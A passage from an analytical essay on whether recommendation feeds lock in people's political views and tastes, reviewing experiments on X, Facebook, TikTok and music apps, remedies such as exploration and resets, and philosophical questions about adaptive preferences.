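|---|---|---|
| None | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% |
| Temporary | 25% and 10% | 10% and 25% |
| Lasting | 25% and 10% | 25% and 25% |

If switching off a feed changes nothing, either the feed never had an effect or its effect has already become fixed, so a trial that only switches a feed off can't detect lock-in. A trial that only switches one on can show whether the feed has an effect, but not whether that effect lasts. Running both trials on the same kind of people can distinguish between no effect, a temporary effect and a lasting one.

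### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied users of X's two feeds at the same time. The algorithmic feed is the default, and the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In July 2023 the researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

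The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people had to switch feeds, and others kept the one they already had. At the end, 4,965 people completed the survey, and 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of people's views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

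The raw figures for all four groups show the pattern:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose policy priorities that Republicans emphasise | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
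| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

On the three opinion questions, people who had just switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm shifts people's opinions within weeks and the change then lasts.

Differences in what the feeds showed may explain why views moved. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The algorithm also showed fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%) and more from political activists.

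Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because users keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. If the algorithm shows a user posts from a conservative activist and the user follows that account, its posts keep appearing after the user returns to the chronological feed.

### How strong is the case for persistence?

The evidence for persistence comes from comparing a group that gained the algorithm with one that lost it. Nobody in the experiment switched to the algorithm and then back. Participants also answered the final survey while they were still supposed to be on their assigned feed, so the researchers didn't measure how long newly acquired views lasted. The claim in a Nature Asia press summary that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed" is therefore stronger than the design supports.

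These groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. Users of the chronological feed had switched away from the default. They were slightly older than the others, more often white, more likely to have attended college (63% vs. 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% vs. 68%).

The groups might also respond differently to the same posts. People who choose a chronological feed may read political posts closely, while people who accept the default may skim them. Switching the algorithm on could then change the first group's views, while switching it off would leave the second group's unchanged because it had never influenced them, not because their views had become fixed.

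Gauthier and colleagues tested this explanation by first reweighting the data so that the two groups had matching demographics, and the results held. Then they used what they knew about each person to predict which feed that person would have chosen. If background explained the asymmetry, people who resembled chronological users should have reacted more strongly to a switch, whichever feed they started on. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind. They also checked that the results weren't caused by people dropping out of the study.

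The prediction test is fairly weak because the measured differences between the groups are too small to predict anyone's choice of feed very well. The data didn't include the traits most likely to matter, such as a desire for control. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out differences of this sort.

The experiment was also short, so it counts against a quick return to earlier views but not a slow one. If the algorithm had moved its long-time users by the same 0.12 standard deviations, and half of that change would fade in six months without it, these users would have moved back by only about 0.02 after seven weeks on the chronological feed. The reported result for this group implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04, which is too large to detect such a small change. Celia Díaz Catalán, one of the outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's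 (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also notes that nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade in the long term.

Even so, the experiment is better evidence of lock-in than the urn models or the TikTok audits, because it measured real people's views and assigned their feeds at random. There is strong evidence that X's algorithm changed some users' views. The claim that the change lasts is plausible, but it assumes that the two groups were alike in ways that nobody measured.

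### Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

An earlier and better-known experiment ran only the second half of the test. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, and their feeds changed substantially. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

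This is good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months does little to change political attitudes. Many people also took it as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect, but these users had already spent time with the algorithm, so the result fits both the first and the last row of the table on cooking videos. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no significant effect on attitudes, although switching it on did. Facebook and Instagram could have had a similar effect on people when they first joined, or none at all, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

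Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, showed people slanted recommendations on a video site built to resemble YouTube. They collected the recommendations from YouTube itself and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

In the first three experiments, participants answered survey questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned a week later to watch videos. After each video, the site offered four more. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video the person had just watched, and one took the other. In the balanced version, two took each side. Participants chose up to five videos over 15 to 30 minutes and then answered the questions again. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the sequence, and the videos either became more extreme or stayed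 at the same level.

The slanted recommendations moderately changed the mix of videos suggested after the first one. This affected what people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did shift the opinions of people with moderate views.

These experiments suggest that a slanted feed doesn't change most people's minds in an evening. They provide little evidence about lock-in, because if recommendations have no immediate effect, there is no effect to persist. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users. The trial on X exposed people to the algorithm for seven weeks, and the average shift was still small.

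### The account or the person

Suppose Ruth's feed is still full of cooking a year after she boiled the kettle. The cause may be her account, which contains her viewing history, the creators she follows and the system's profile of her, or it may be that Ruth now wants cooking videos. Swapping accounts would separate the two explanations. If a stranger with no interest in cooking opened Ruth's account and found cooking everywhere, the account would be locked in. If Ruth opened a blank account with a wide range of videos and still chose cooking, her taste would have lasted too.

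A person's tastes and the recommendations her account gets can become fixed independently. The student who was sick of Disney had lost interest in it but still got recommendations for it. Someone else might lose an old account and rebuild the same feed within a day because her tastes really had changed.

The experiment on X is more direct evidence of lock-in for the account than for the person. The browser extension showed the researchers what each participant's chronological feed would contain, even if the participant was using the algorithm. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who switched back would therefore return to a different chronological feed from the one she had left.

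This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. It also looks high given how few people were involved. Only an extra 3.7% of users followed any conservative account. Even if their feeds became entirely conservative, that would raise the average by only 3.7 points. Either people who already followed such accounts added more of them, or the true difference is near the bottom of the range.

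It is harder to say whether the people had changed permanently. Long-time users of the algorithm kept their views when they switched to the chronological feed, but they also kept following the same accounts. Their views may have become fixed, or daily posts from those accounts may have sustained them.

Two other kinds of experiment suggest that political attitudes depend partly on this continuing supply. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced people's political polarization. Deactivation cuts off the accounts a person follows as well as the algorithm's suggestions. But it also changes much else, such as how people spend their time, so losing those accounts may not be what reduced polarization.

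*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes a more targeted test, in which field experiments with 494 and 1,133 people paid some users of X to unfollow highly partisan influencers. According to the paper's abstract, these users' feelings towards the opposing party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. If their hostility had become fixed, removing a few accounts should have made little difference. The result also shows how a user's follow list can help preserve a change, since a user who unfollows someone stops seeing that person's posts unless she follows them again or the algorithm brings them back.

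Viewing histories may matter less than follows on some platforms. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hosseinmardi and others in which automated YouTube accounts copied the viewing histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos. The recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history. New viewing can reduce the influence of old viewing, but a follow stays in place until the user cancels it.

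In the experiment on X, party identification, the closest measure of self-description, did not change. A statement from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. That is possible, but so far the experiment shows a change in opinions without a change in identity.

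### Tastes after the recommendations stop

Political opinions are an imperfect guide to tastes in music or cooking because they are tied to parties and news events, and a person may have held them for decades. A weak taste might be easier to shift, and it might also fade sooner. Madison and Schiölde's experiment ended with the last hearing, so it did not measure how long the listeners' new liking lasted.

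Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) came closer to an on-and-off test in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*. They recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not especially familiar with electronic music. For the first four weeks, participants kept listening to whatever they liked. For the next four, they received a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday. Half heard a different genre in each session, and the other half heard only trance. The researchers questioned them again four weeks after the mixes stopped.

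Participants' openness to listening to electronic music, rated from 0 to 5, rose slightly by the end of the mixes. A month later, it was no longer significantly higher than at the start. Their scores on a test of implicit associations, designed to detect attitudes that people may not report, moved slightly towards neutral and stayed closer to neutral a month later. But individual scores on this test were unstable, with a correlation of only 0.34 between the first and last measurements. Hearing varied genres rather than trance alone made no detectable difference to either score.

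The results suggest a small effect that mostly faded, but participants heard only an hour of recommended music, in 20 sessions of three minutes. Most were also open to electronic music at the start, with a median score of 4 out of 5, so their scores had little room to rise. Everyone received recommendations, so there was no comparison group to show how the scores would have changed without them.

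The participants remembered a bigger change. At the end, they rated their earlier openness at 2.9 out of 5 on average and their current openness at 3.5. The surveys used different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But people may also overestimate how much a series of recommendations has changed them, so researchers measuring lock-in should ask about tastes before the recommendations begin instead of relying on memory.

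### One clip, eight weeks later

A much larger trial tracked people's viewing for eight weeks after a change to their feed ended. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the app raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

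The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, while late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed an interest that the recommender had underestimated, as Ruth's app had underestimated her interest in pottery. Once some users had responded to a clip, the system could update their profiles and keep showing them related videos after the campaign ended.

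On this account, the lasting change was mainly in the recommender system. The researchers separately analyzed what the app recommended and how often people watched it. Recommendations increased most in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. People also became more likely to watch what they were shown in almost all categories, including those unrelated to celebrities. If the clips had simply made people fonder of celebrities, this rise should have been concentrated in the related categories. The campaign's ranking change did not affect live broadcasts, and the time people spent on them stayed the same.

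The clips may not explain the whole difference. Only 18% of the users in the campaign group received one, compared with 2% of the others. To explain all of it, the clips would have had to raise late-night use by about 93% among the people who saw one because of the boost, which is a very large effect for a video of less than thirty seconds.

The changes in the mix of topics are also less certain than the changes in use. Gaming videos made up about 3.9% of recommendations in the comparison group. Relative to that, their share was 3.85% higher during the campaign and 3.89% higher over the following eight weeks, or about 0.15 percentage points. Because the gap barely changed after the campaign ended, it might also have existed before the campaign began. The paper's main checks for similarity between the groups cover demographics and time spent on the app, but not topics. Its margins of error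 also appear to be calculated as if each day of a person's viewing were an independent observation, which would make small differences look more certain than they are.

The idea that the recommender causes much of the persistence also fits Spotify's podcast trial, where the suggestions came from a fixed list and the differences in listening faded afterwards. But the two services differ in many other ways, and no one in either trial was asked what they would choose without a recommender.

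### How long anyone has waited

The longest follow-up in these trials of what people watch or listen to is eight weeks. Trials on other subjects have followed people for longer. In a trial on X in Nigeria, Fraiberger and co-authors (2026) ran a 20-week campaign of video messages from celebrities, drawing on a pool of 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. The messages reduced hateful content by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about 75% of that reduction persisted over the next four months.

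*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) measures persistence with a number that is 1 if the whole effect remains and 0 if none does. A similar measure would be useful for recommenders, because lock-in is a matter of degree. If a feed raised cooking from 10% to 25% of Ruth's free choices, and the share was 16% three months after the feed was removed, 40% of the change would have lasted. The 75% persistence in the Nigerian trial can't be used as an estimate for recommenders, because the trial tested messages.

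Platforms could run much longer tests, and sometimes do. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its long-term effect on the number of daily users. Facebook, like YouTube, has seen an effect reverse. When it removed several quality checks from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years.

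These long experiments generally keep the change in place, because a company usually wants to know the effect of adopting a feature permanently, so they measure how an effect develops while its cause continues. To test for lock-in as well, a platform could end the change and keep measuring the same users.

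## Exploration, user controls and resets

Platforms and users already have several ways to loosen the feedback loop, and each provides a test for identity cascades. If a feed has trapped people at a local preference maximum, loosening the loop should eventually leave them better off. But the same change might also improve the system's data or remove videos they disliked, so a gain wouldn't prove that they had been trapped. A few weeks without a gain wouldn't rule it out either, since some tastes take longer to form.

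| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The system shows some items that it doesn't expect to score best | The ranking of everything else |
| Slower updating | Each response changes the profile less | The direction of the change |
| Demotion | One kind of item ranks lower | The profile and the user's tastes |
| Topic controls | The user edits the profile | The system's inferences from later viewing |
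| Reset | The profile starts again from nothing | The user's habits |
| Feed without profiling | The profile no longer affects what the user sees | The user's habits, and often the accounts she follows |

### Two reasons to explore

A recommender can explore by reserving part of each list for items other than its top picks. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that fills some places with the items it rates highest and draws the others at random, with better odds for higher-rated items. Platforms also explore to help creators. TikTok sometimes guarantees a creator a minimum number of views, according to an essay on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

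Exploration can gather data about items or help users find new interests. Showing a new pottery video to a thousand people helps Ruth's app estimate how good the video is. If the app shows Ruth her first pottery video in months, she may learn that she likes pottery. Better data about videos could improve her cooking recommendations without introducing her to other subjects.

Chen and colleagues focus on helping users find new interests. One of their methods multiplies the system's reward when a user responds well to a subject that is new to her. If pottery is new to Ruth and the multiplier is 2, a pottery video she enjoys counts double, while one she swipes past earns nothing, however surprising it was. They also connect casual users becoming regular ones with recommendations that are both surprising and relevant. Becoming a regular user is a better sign than a click, but people can do so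 for many reasons.

Ordinary trials tend to miss the benefit of learning about items. They often find that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it, because the users in the trial sit through the failed recommendations while everyone benefits from what the system learns. Google's engineers therefore also measured how exploration changed the catalogue of a short-video service with billions of users, and linked growth in that catalogue to users' long-term experience. This is a good reason for a platform to explore, but it is not evidence that anyone was stuck, because users with settled tastes would also benefit from a larger supply of good videos.

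### New interests suggested by language models

A recommender trained only on past viewing has little basis for suggesting anything outside it. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google uses two language models to suggest new interests on a short-video service. The first proposes new interests based on two that a user already has. The second, trained on users' responses to earlier proposals, picks the most promising. For example, people interested in dogs and special-effects photography responded better to wildlife documentaries than to boats. An ordinary recommender then chooses videos on the new subject.

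The engineers had first tried to train a single model both to propose new subjects and to please users. It soon learned which words earned high scores and kept proposing subjects like cats, toys and the pop group BTS. Adding the second model made recommendations slightly less novel than using the first alone, but the pair still showed a larger share of videos on unfamiliar subjects than the service's other recommenders. Users also finished more of the recommended videos and engaged with more subjects than with the first model alone. The paper doesn't give exact figures for these gains.

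*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Google trial in which a language model read the titles of videos a person had watched, described the person's interests and suggested related new ones. For each request, the system picked one existing and one new interest at random, and added matching videos to the candidates for ranking.

The trial ran for more than 30 days. The number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. If the average person engaged with ten topics, the first figure would mean one extra topic for every 250 people. The researchers say the feature turned discoveries into long-term interests, but the trial covered only about a month and the feature was still running, so the results can't show how long an interest lasts.

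This trial barely weakened the feedback loop, so its small effect is little evidence of what more exploration would do. Ranking models trained on earlier behaviour still filtered the videos on new interests, and users saw 40.91% fewer of them than of videos matching their existing interests. When one did appear, users were 13.6% more likely to watch it. The usual system may therefore overlook subjects people would enjoy, although the ranking models presumably let through the most promising of these videos, and the rest might have done worse.

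### Recommending what people are curious about

Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, try to estimate what a person would like to find out. Their measure combines three quantities:

- how far an item is from what the person already knows
- how much she knows about similar items
- how big a step she has recently been used to taking

In this model, curiosity about a subject rises and then falls as the subject gets further from a person's present tastes. It also requires some related knowledge, because someone who knows nothing about a subject can't tell what she is missing. For Ruth, a video about forging kitchen knives might score well and one about pottery glazes might score close to zero. The method could still lead her to pottery through a series of related subjects, perhaps from noodles to the bowls they come in, but only if she enjoyed each step. It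 is less suited to reaching a taste that has nothing in common with her present ones.

The field trial ran for one month in 2021 on a large Asian video-streaming service. It split 516,201 users between the existing recommender and a version that added the curiosity score to the existing relevance score. The new version raised the share of recommendations that users clicked by 2.75 percentage points and the share of videos they finished by 1.97 points. Time spent rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation.

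The time figure is hard to reconcile with the other two. The average video lasted about three minutes, so 2.75 extra clicks per hundred recommendations would add at most about 0.08 minutes of viewing per recommendation. The rest would have to come from people watching much more after each click, for example because the new version led them to longer videos.

The effect also varied greatly with age. Compared with users who hadn't given their age, the gain in clicks was 11.46 points larger for people under 30 and 13.84 points smaller for people over 60. Fewer than a quarter of users were over 60, and the average gain was only 2.75 points, so the older group must have clicked less than it would have under the old system. Li and Tuzhilin accept that the method can backfire with people who prefer familiar content, and there was no sign that loosening the feedback loop for a month benefited those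 users.

Better data about videos probably doesn't explain the gains, since both versions used the same relevance score. That makes this trial more relevant to local maxima than trials that mainly improve the catalogue. But it measured only engagement, so it doesn't show whether anyone's viewing became more varied or whether anyone acquired a taste. People can click on a video out of curiosity and never return to the subject. One established use of curiosity that the researchers cite is writing headlines that hold back the key fact.

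### Learning more slowly

Kalimeris and colleagues suggested weakening the feedback loop by having the system adjust the profile less after each response. They tested this only in simulations because they considered it infeasible to change these settings in a working system. In one version, the adjustments shrank to half their original size after 20 rounds, a third after 40, and so on. Recommendations stayed more varied than with full-size adjustments.

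In their model, this mostly delays the process. Over 200 rounds, the adjustments add up to

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 59

full-size ones, so the system has moved roughly as far as the original would have in 59 rounds. Their proof that preferences keep growing applies whatever the size of the adjustments. A long enough delay could still help a real person, since something else might change her tastes in the meantime.

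Learning that slows as a profile ages also gives early responses more influence. Under this schedule, the response to the first video moves the profile six times as far as an equally surprising response to the 101st. If Ruth responds to the first video as she does because she is waiting for a kettle to boil, the system will take longer to correct its mistake about her preferences.

### Showing less of one thing

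Kalimeris and colleagues tested demotion instead, on Facebook videos with borderline nudity that the platform's rules allowed. If these averaged more than 25% of the video recommendations a person saw over a week, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 in that person's later sessions. The three-week trial had 37,000 people in the treatment group and 37,000 in the control group.

The treated group saw progressively less borderline content than the control group, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. If the original ranking had been the best for engagement, such a sharp cut to a quarter of these people's feeds should have reduced their interactions. The system had probably settled on showing this group too much borderline content.

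That is consistent with a local maximum, but also with simpler explanations. People may have tired of the videos, or they may have watched without liking them while the system wrongly treated their attention as interest. The experiment didn't measure what people wanted before or after. It shows that people who were seeing a lot of one kind of content benefited from seeing less of it, but demoting cooking videos might not help people with cooking-heavy feeds.

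### What users can change for themselves

The platform decides how to use exploration and demotion. Users have also gained more direct controls, which differ in how much of the feedback loop they affect.

On TikTok, users can refresh the For You feed, block keywords and mark videos "Not Interested". In 2025 the app also added sliders for seeing more or less of broad topics. YouTube lets people clear their watch history, and in late 2025 it began testing a home feed that users could steer by typing what they wanted to see. Instagram has let users reset their recommendations since late 2024, and it later added a list of topics they can edit. Instagram extended that list to the main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users still couldn't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Instagram tested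 more ways to reach the list, but Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the tests left out some of users' biggest requests.

These controls work best for people who know what is wrong. The student who was sick of Disney could have removed it from a topic list in a few seconds. Ruth can't ask for pottery if it has never occurred to her that she might like it, and someone at a local maximum may have no complaint.

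However, people can spot some of a system's mistakes if it describes their profile in ordinary words. The 2026 Google researchers surveyed thousands of US users about a language model's labels for groups of videos they remembered watching. More than 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, but only 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject. Common complaints included outdated interests and interests inferred from sporadic activity, which would include the Disney and kettle examples. The researchers list user correction of these descriptions as future work.

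### Feeds without a profile

European law gives users a more drastic option. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Such a feed might show the newest posts from accounts a user follows, or videos that are popular with everyone. The law doesn't require platforms to make this version the default.

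Instagram began letting teenagers in the United States opt out of its algorithm in December 2026. Meta made the change as part of a settlement with state attorneys general and didn't give adults the option, according to Bell's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out of the Instagram algorithm* (2026).

A feed without profiling doesn't use a person's past viewing to choose what to show her, but other feedback loops can remain. A feed of popular videos can still make early hits more popular, and a chronological feed depends on the accounts a user already follows, some of which the old algorithm may have suggested. The earlier experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X give little reason to expect that switching to such a feed will quickly change people's political attitudes.

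Few people use tools for limiting unwanted content, partly because the tools are hard to use or don't work well, according to earlier research cited by Kaplan and colleagues. TikTok's "Not Interested" button, for instance, is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video. A prominent choice can attract more users. About a quarter of the people recruited for the 2023 experiment on X had already switched to the chronological feed. If most people never change a setting, its average effect across the platform will be small, even if it makes a large difference to those who do.

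### Whether a changed feed stays changed

The "Not Interested" button can work well at reducing unwanted recommendations while someone keeps pressing it. In the TikTok audit with copied accounts, skipping cooking videos roughly halved their share of the feed, to 16%. On accounts that watched the videos and then marked them "Not Interested", the share fell to 4.75%, not significantly different from the share on accounts with no personalisation.

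Kaplan and colleagues then ran five tests for each of three topics to see what happened when an account resumed watching a topic it had rejected. Each account first rejected the topic over 200 videos, either by skipping or by using the button. For the next 200 videos, some accounts watched the topic again while matching accounts kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the returning account received significantly more videos on the topic than its match.

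| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore gave more lasting protection than skipping, though it sometimes wore off. A relapse isn't necessarily a fault in the system, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again appears to want them. For someone trying to give up betting, however, watching betting videos in a single evening of weakness could undo much of their effort.

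These accounts rejected one subject without taking up another. A real person who turned away from cooking might find something else to watch, which would help keep the feed from changing back. She might also be less consistent than a script. Some TikTok users say that "Not Interested" doesn't work, and the researchers point out that a measurable reduction can still fall short of what users expect.

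### What a reset can and cannot repair

A reset clears Ruth's profile, but she starts the new feed with the same habits. Whether the reset helps her depends on how her old feed filled up with cooking.

Suppose that months of cooking videos have changed her taste, so that she is now twice as responsive to cooking as to pottery. In the squared rule from the urn models, this doubles cooking's weight, and the reset leaves one ball for each genre. The chance that she watches cooking first is 2/3. If she does, the chance that the next video is about cooking rises to 8/9. If she watches pottery first, it falls to 1/3. Across all possible sequences, cooking takes over again about 80% of the time, because her own responses now favor it.

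If Ruth has always been twice as ready to respond to pottery as to cooking, and cooking took over through an unlucky start, a reset gives pottery an 80% chance of taking over this time. A reset is therefore a better remedy for a wrong profile than for a changed taste. It could also help researchers tell the two apart, if they knew what people liked before using the app. Without that information, a feed that fills with cooking again might only mean that Ruth liked cooking all along.

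Resetting the music app would not help Ruth. She would still enjoy folk more than her first few jazz songs, so the app would soon go back to folk. Knight's argument that prediction errors can help listeners fits her case better than any argument for a clean start. She needs to hear enough jazz to start enjoying it more than folk, whether through the app's mistakes, deliberate exploration or the friend with the two albums.

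## Whether a narrowed taste is a worse one

Resets and other remedies can move a person from one taste to another. Whether that does her any good depends on the fourth claim in an identity cascade, that the loop kept her from a better alternative. The argument for that claim might go like this:

1. The person's taste grew out of an accident, such as a video she left running.
2. A different accident would have given her a different taste.
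3. She would have been better off with the different taste.
4. The feedback loop therefore harmed her.

The audits and urn models make the first two premises plausible for some feeds. The third doesn't follow from them.

### What an accidental start proves

Most tastes begin by accident. A girl takes up the cello because her school owns a spare one, and a boy supports his uncle's football team. A different school or uncle would have led to a different taste, but few people would say that either child is worse off. Brown (2025) points out in *Recommended Selves* that people relied on recommendations from friends and guidebooks long before software made any, and that those recommendations helped make them who they are.

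The first two premises also apply equally to people with opposite tastes. If a jazz lover might have loved opera instead, the reverse is true of an opera lover. Both tastes may have started by accident, but that can't show that each person would have been better off with the other's taste.

Suppose a person could acquire any of ten tastes, would enjoy each to a different degree, and ends up with one at random. Nine people in ten will miss the taste they would have enjoyed most, whether the one they got came from a feed, a school or an uncle. To show that a feed harms people, we therefore have to compare it with whatever would have shaped their tastes otherwise.

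Narrowness doesn't show that a taste is worse either, because it can take time to learn to enjoy something. If there were ten genres that Ruth would learn to enjoy as slowly as jazz, playing 100 songs from one of them would give her the same 772.5 points as jazz did. Playing ten from each would give her only 525, because she would keep leaving a genre just as she was learning to like it. Over 1,000 songs, the advantage of staying with one genre shrinks to about 3%, and boredom could easily reverse it.

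The third premise is easier to defend if the loop systematically favours worse tastes. Knight's model gives one reason to expect this, because a short-sighted system neglects tastes that take a long time to form. He adds that larger catalogues make the problem worse, because a platform can keep cycling through familiar items while good unfamiliar ones stay undiscovered. An uncle who loves opera might do better, because he would keep playing it long enough for the taste to form. But Knight's model shows only that good tastes can be lost this way, not how often they are.

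The philosopher Anthony Cross gives another reason in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*. He argues that relying too much on recommendations can reduce people's aesthetic autonomy and lead them to explore less and get less satisfaction from art. He largely blames systems built to captivate their users. These systems, he says, recommend things, and ways of engaging with them, that are attractive and effortless at first but reshape people's "aesthetic personalities" in ways that anchor them to the platform.

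Evidence that recommendations reduce satisfaction would directly support the third premise. The trials on variety can't provide it, because they mostly recorded plays, clicks and purchases. Their results also conflict on whether recommendations reduce exploration.

### A contented jazz listener

Martin, an invented listener, has loved jazz for ten years, ever since an app happened to play him some. He would have loved opera more, but he has never heard a whole opera. Whether he is worse off depends on whose preferences we use to judge.

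The listener's earlier preferences don't help us judge his taste, because he had no opinion about jazz or opera before he used the app. He now prefers jazz, but he would prefer opera if the app had started him on it, so his present preferences don't help either.

We could ask instead what Martin would choose if he fully understood both. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar ideal, in which a user knows everything relevant and has full control over how her preferences develop. They used a random feed in their simulations as a practical substitute for this ideal. By this standard Martin has missed something, but only because the example is set up so that he would have loved opera more. In real life, he might need years of listening to find out, and those years could change what he wants from music.

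The experience of similar people could provide some evidence. Brown defends this kind of reasoning for decisions such as whether to have a child, although philosophers dispute it. Martin's app could ask jazz lovers who later took up opera whether they would rather keep jazz or opera. But they may have taken up opera because it already appealed to them, so their answers might not apply to Martin.

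Expert judgement is another possible standard. Some philosophers think people should try to become "ideal critics", who have the training and experience to appreciate the best art. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* discusses a problem that the philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised for this view, rejects his solutions and doubts that the problem is genuine. Even if such critics ranked opera above jazz, Martin might not enjoy opera more.

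A person can also miss out on a better taste without being harmed. If Martin would have listened to very little music without the app, the app has left him better off, though not as well off as he could be.

### The fox and the grapes

Martin's contentment is weak evidence in the feed's favour if the feed helped produce it. Jon Elster discusses a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's opinion can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would still see no loss, because the fox doesn't want the grapes. Elster's term for a preference that adjusts to what is possible is "adaptive preference".

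Recommenders raise a similar difficulty. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) say recommenders are usually justified on the grounds that they estimate what users prefer and so can recommend things that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. If an app helped create Martin's taste for jazz, satisfying that taste is not independent evidence that the app has served him well.

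But Martin differs from the fox in other ways. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that people form adaptive preferences, in Elster's sense, when they unconsciously give up a desire because it is painful to have one they can't fulfil. Martin never wanted opera, and he could find an opera in seconds. Ruth would be more like the fox if she had wanted pottery videos, failed to get the app to show her any, and then decided that pottery was dull.

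Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. He contrasts them with character planning, in which people deliberately try to change what they want. Martin may not know how his love of jazz began, but he could look through his listening history and find out. If he still loved jazz afterwards, the influence was hidden from him but not covert in Colburn's sense. A taste that could survive only while he believed he had discovered jazz by himself would be more troubling. Researchers could test for this by showing people how their tastes began and then measuring whether those tastes change.

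People may also care about what changed their preferences, whatever they think of the result. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, which people choose, with manipulation, in which someone else deliberately changes their preferences without their permission. An identity cascade that nobody intended fits neither description. Martin might resent having got his taste from a ranking rule, or he might find it funny, whether or not opera would have suited him better.

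### Watching what one wishes one did not

Nina, another invented user, watches celebrity gossip every night. She read novels before she installed the app and says she wishes she still did. Unlike Martin, she knows about the alternative and says she would prefer it.

Nina wants to watch gossip but wishes she didn't want to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would call the first a first-order desire and the second, because it is about her own desires, a second-order desire. Brown uses this distinction to define one part of authenticity as acting on desires one endorses on reflection. The other part is understanding oneself.

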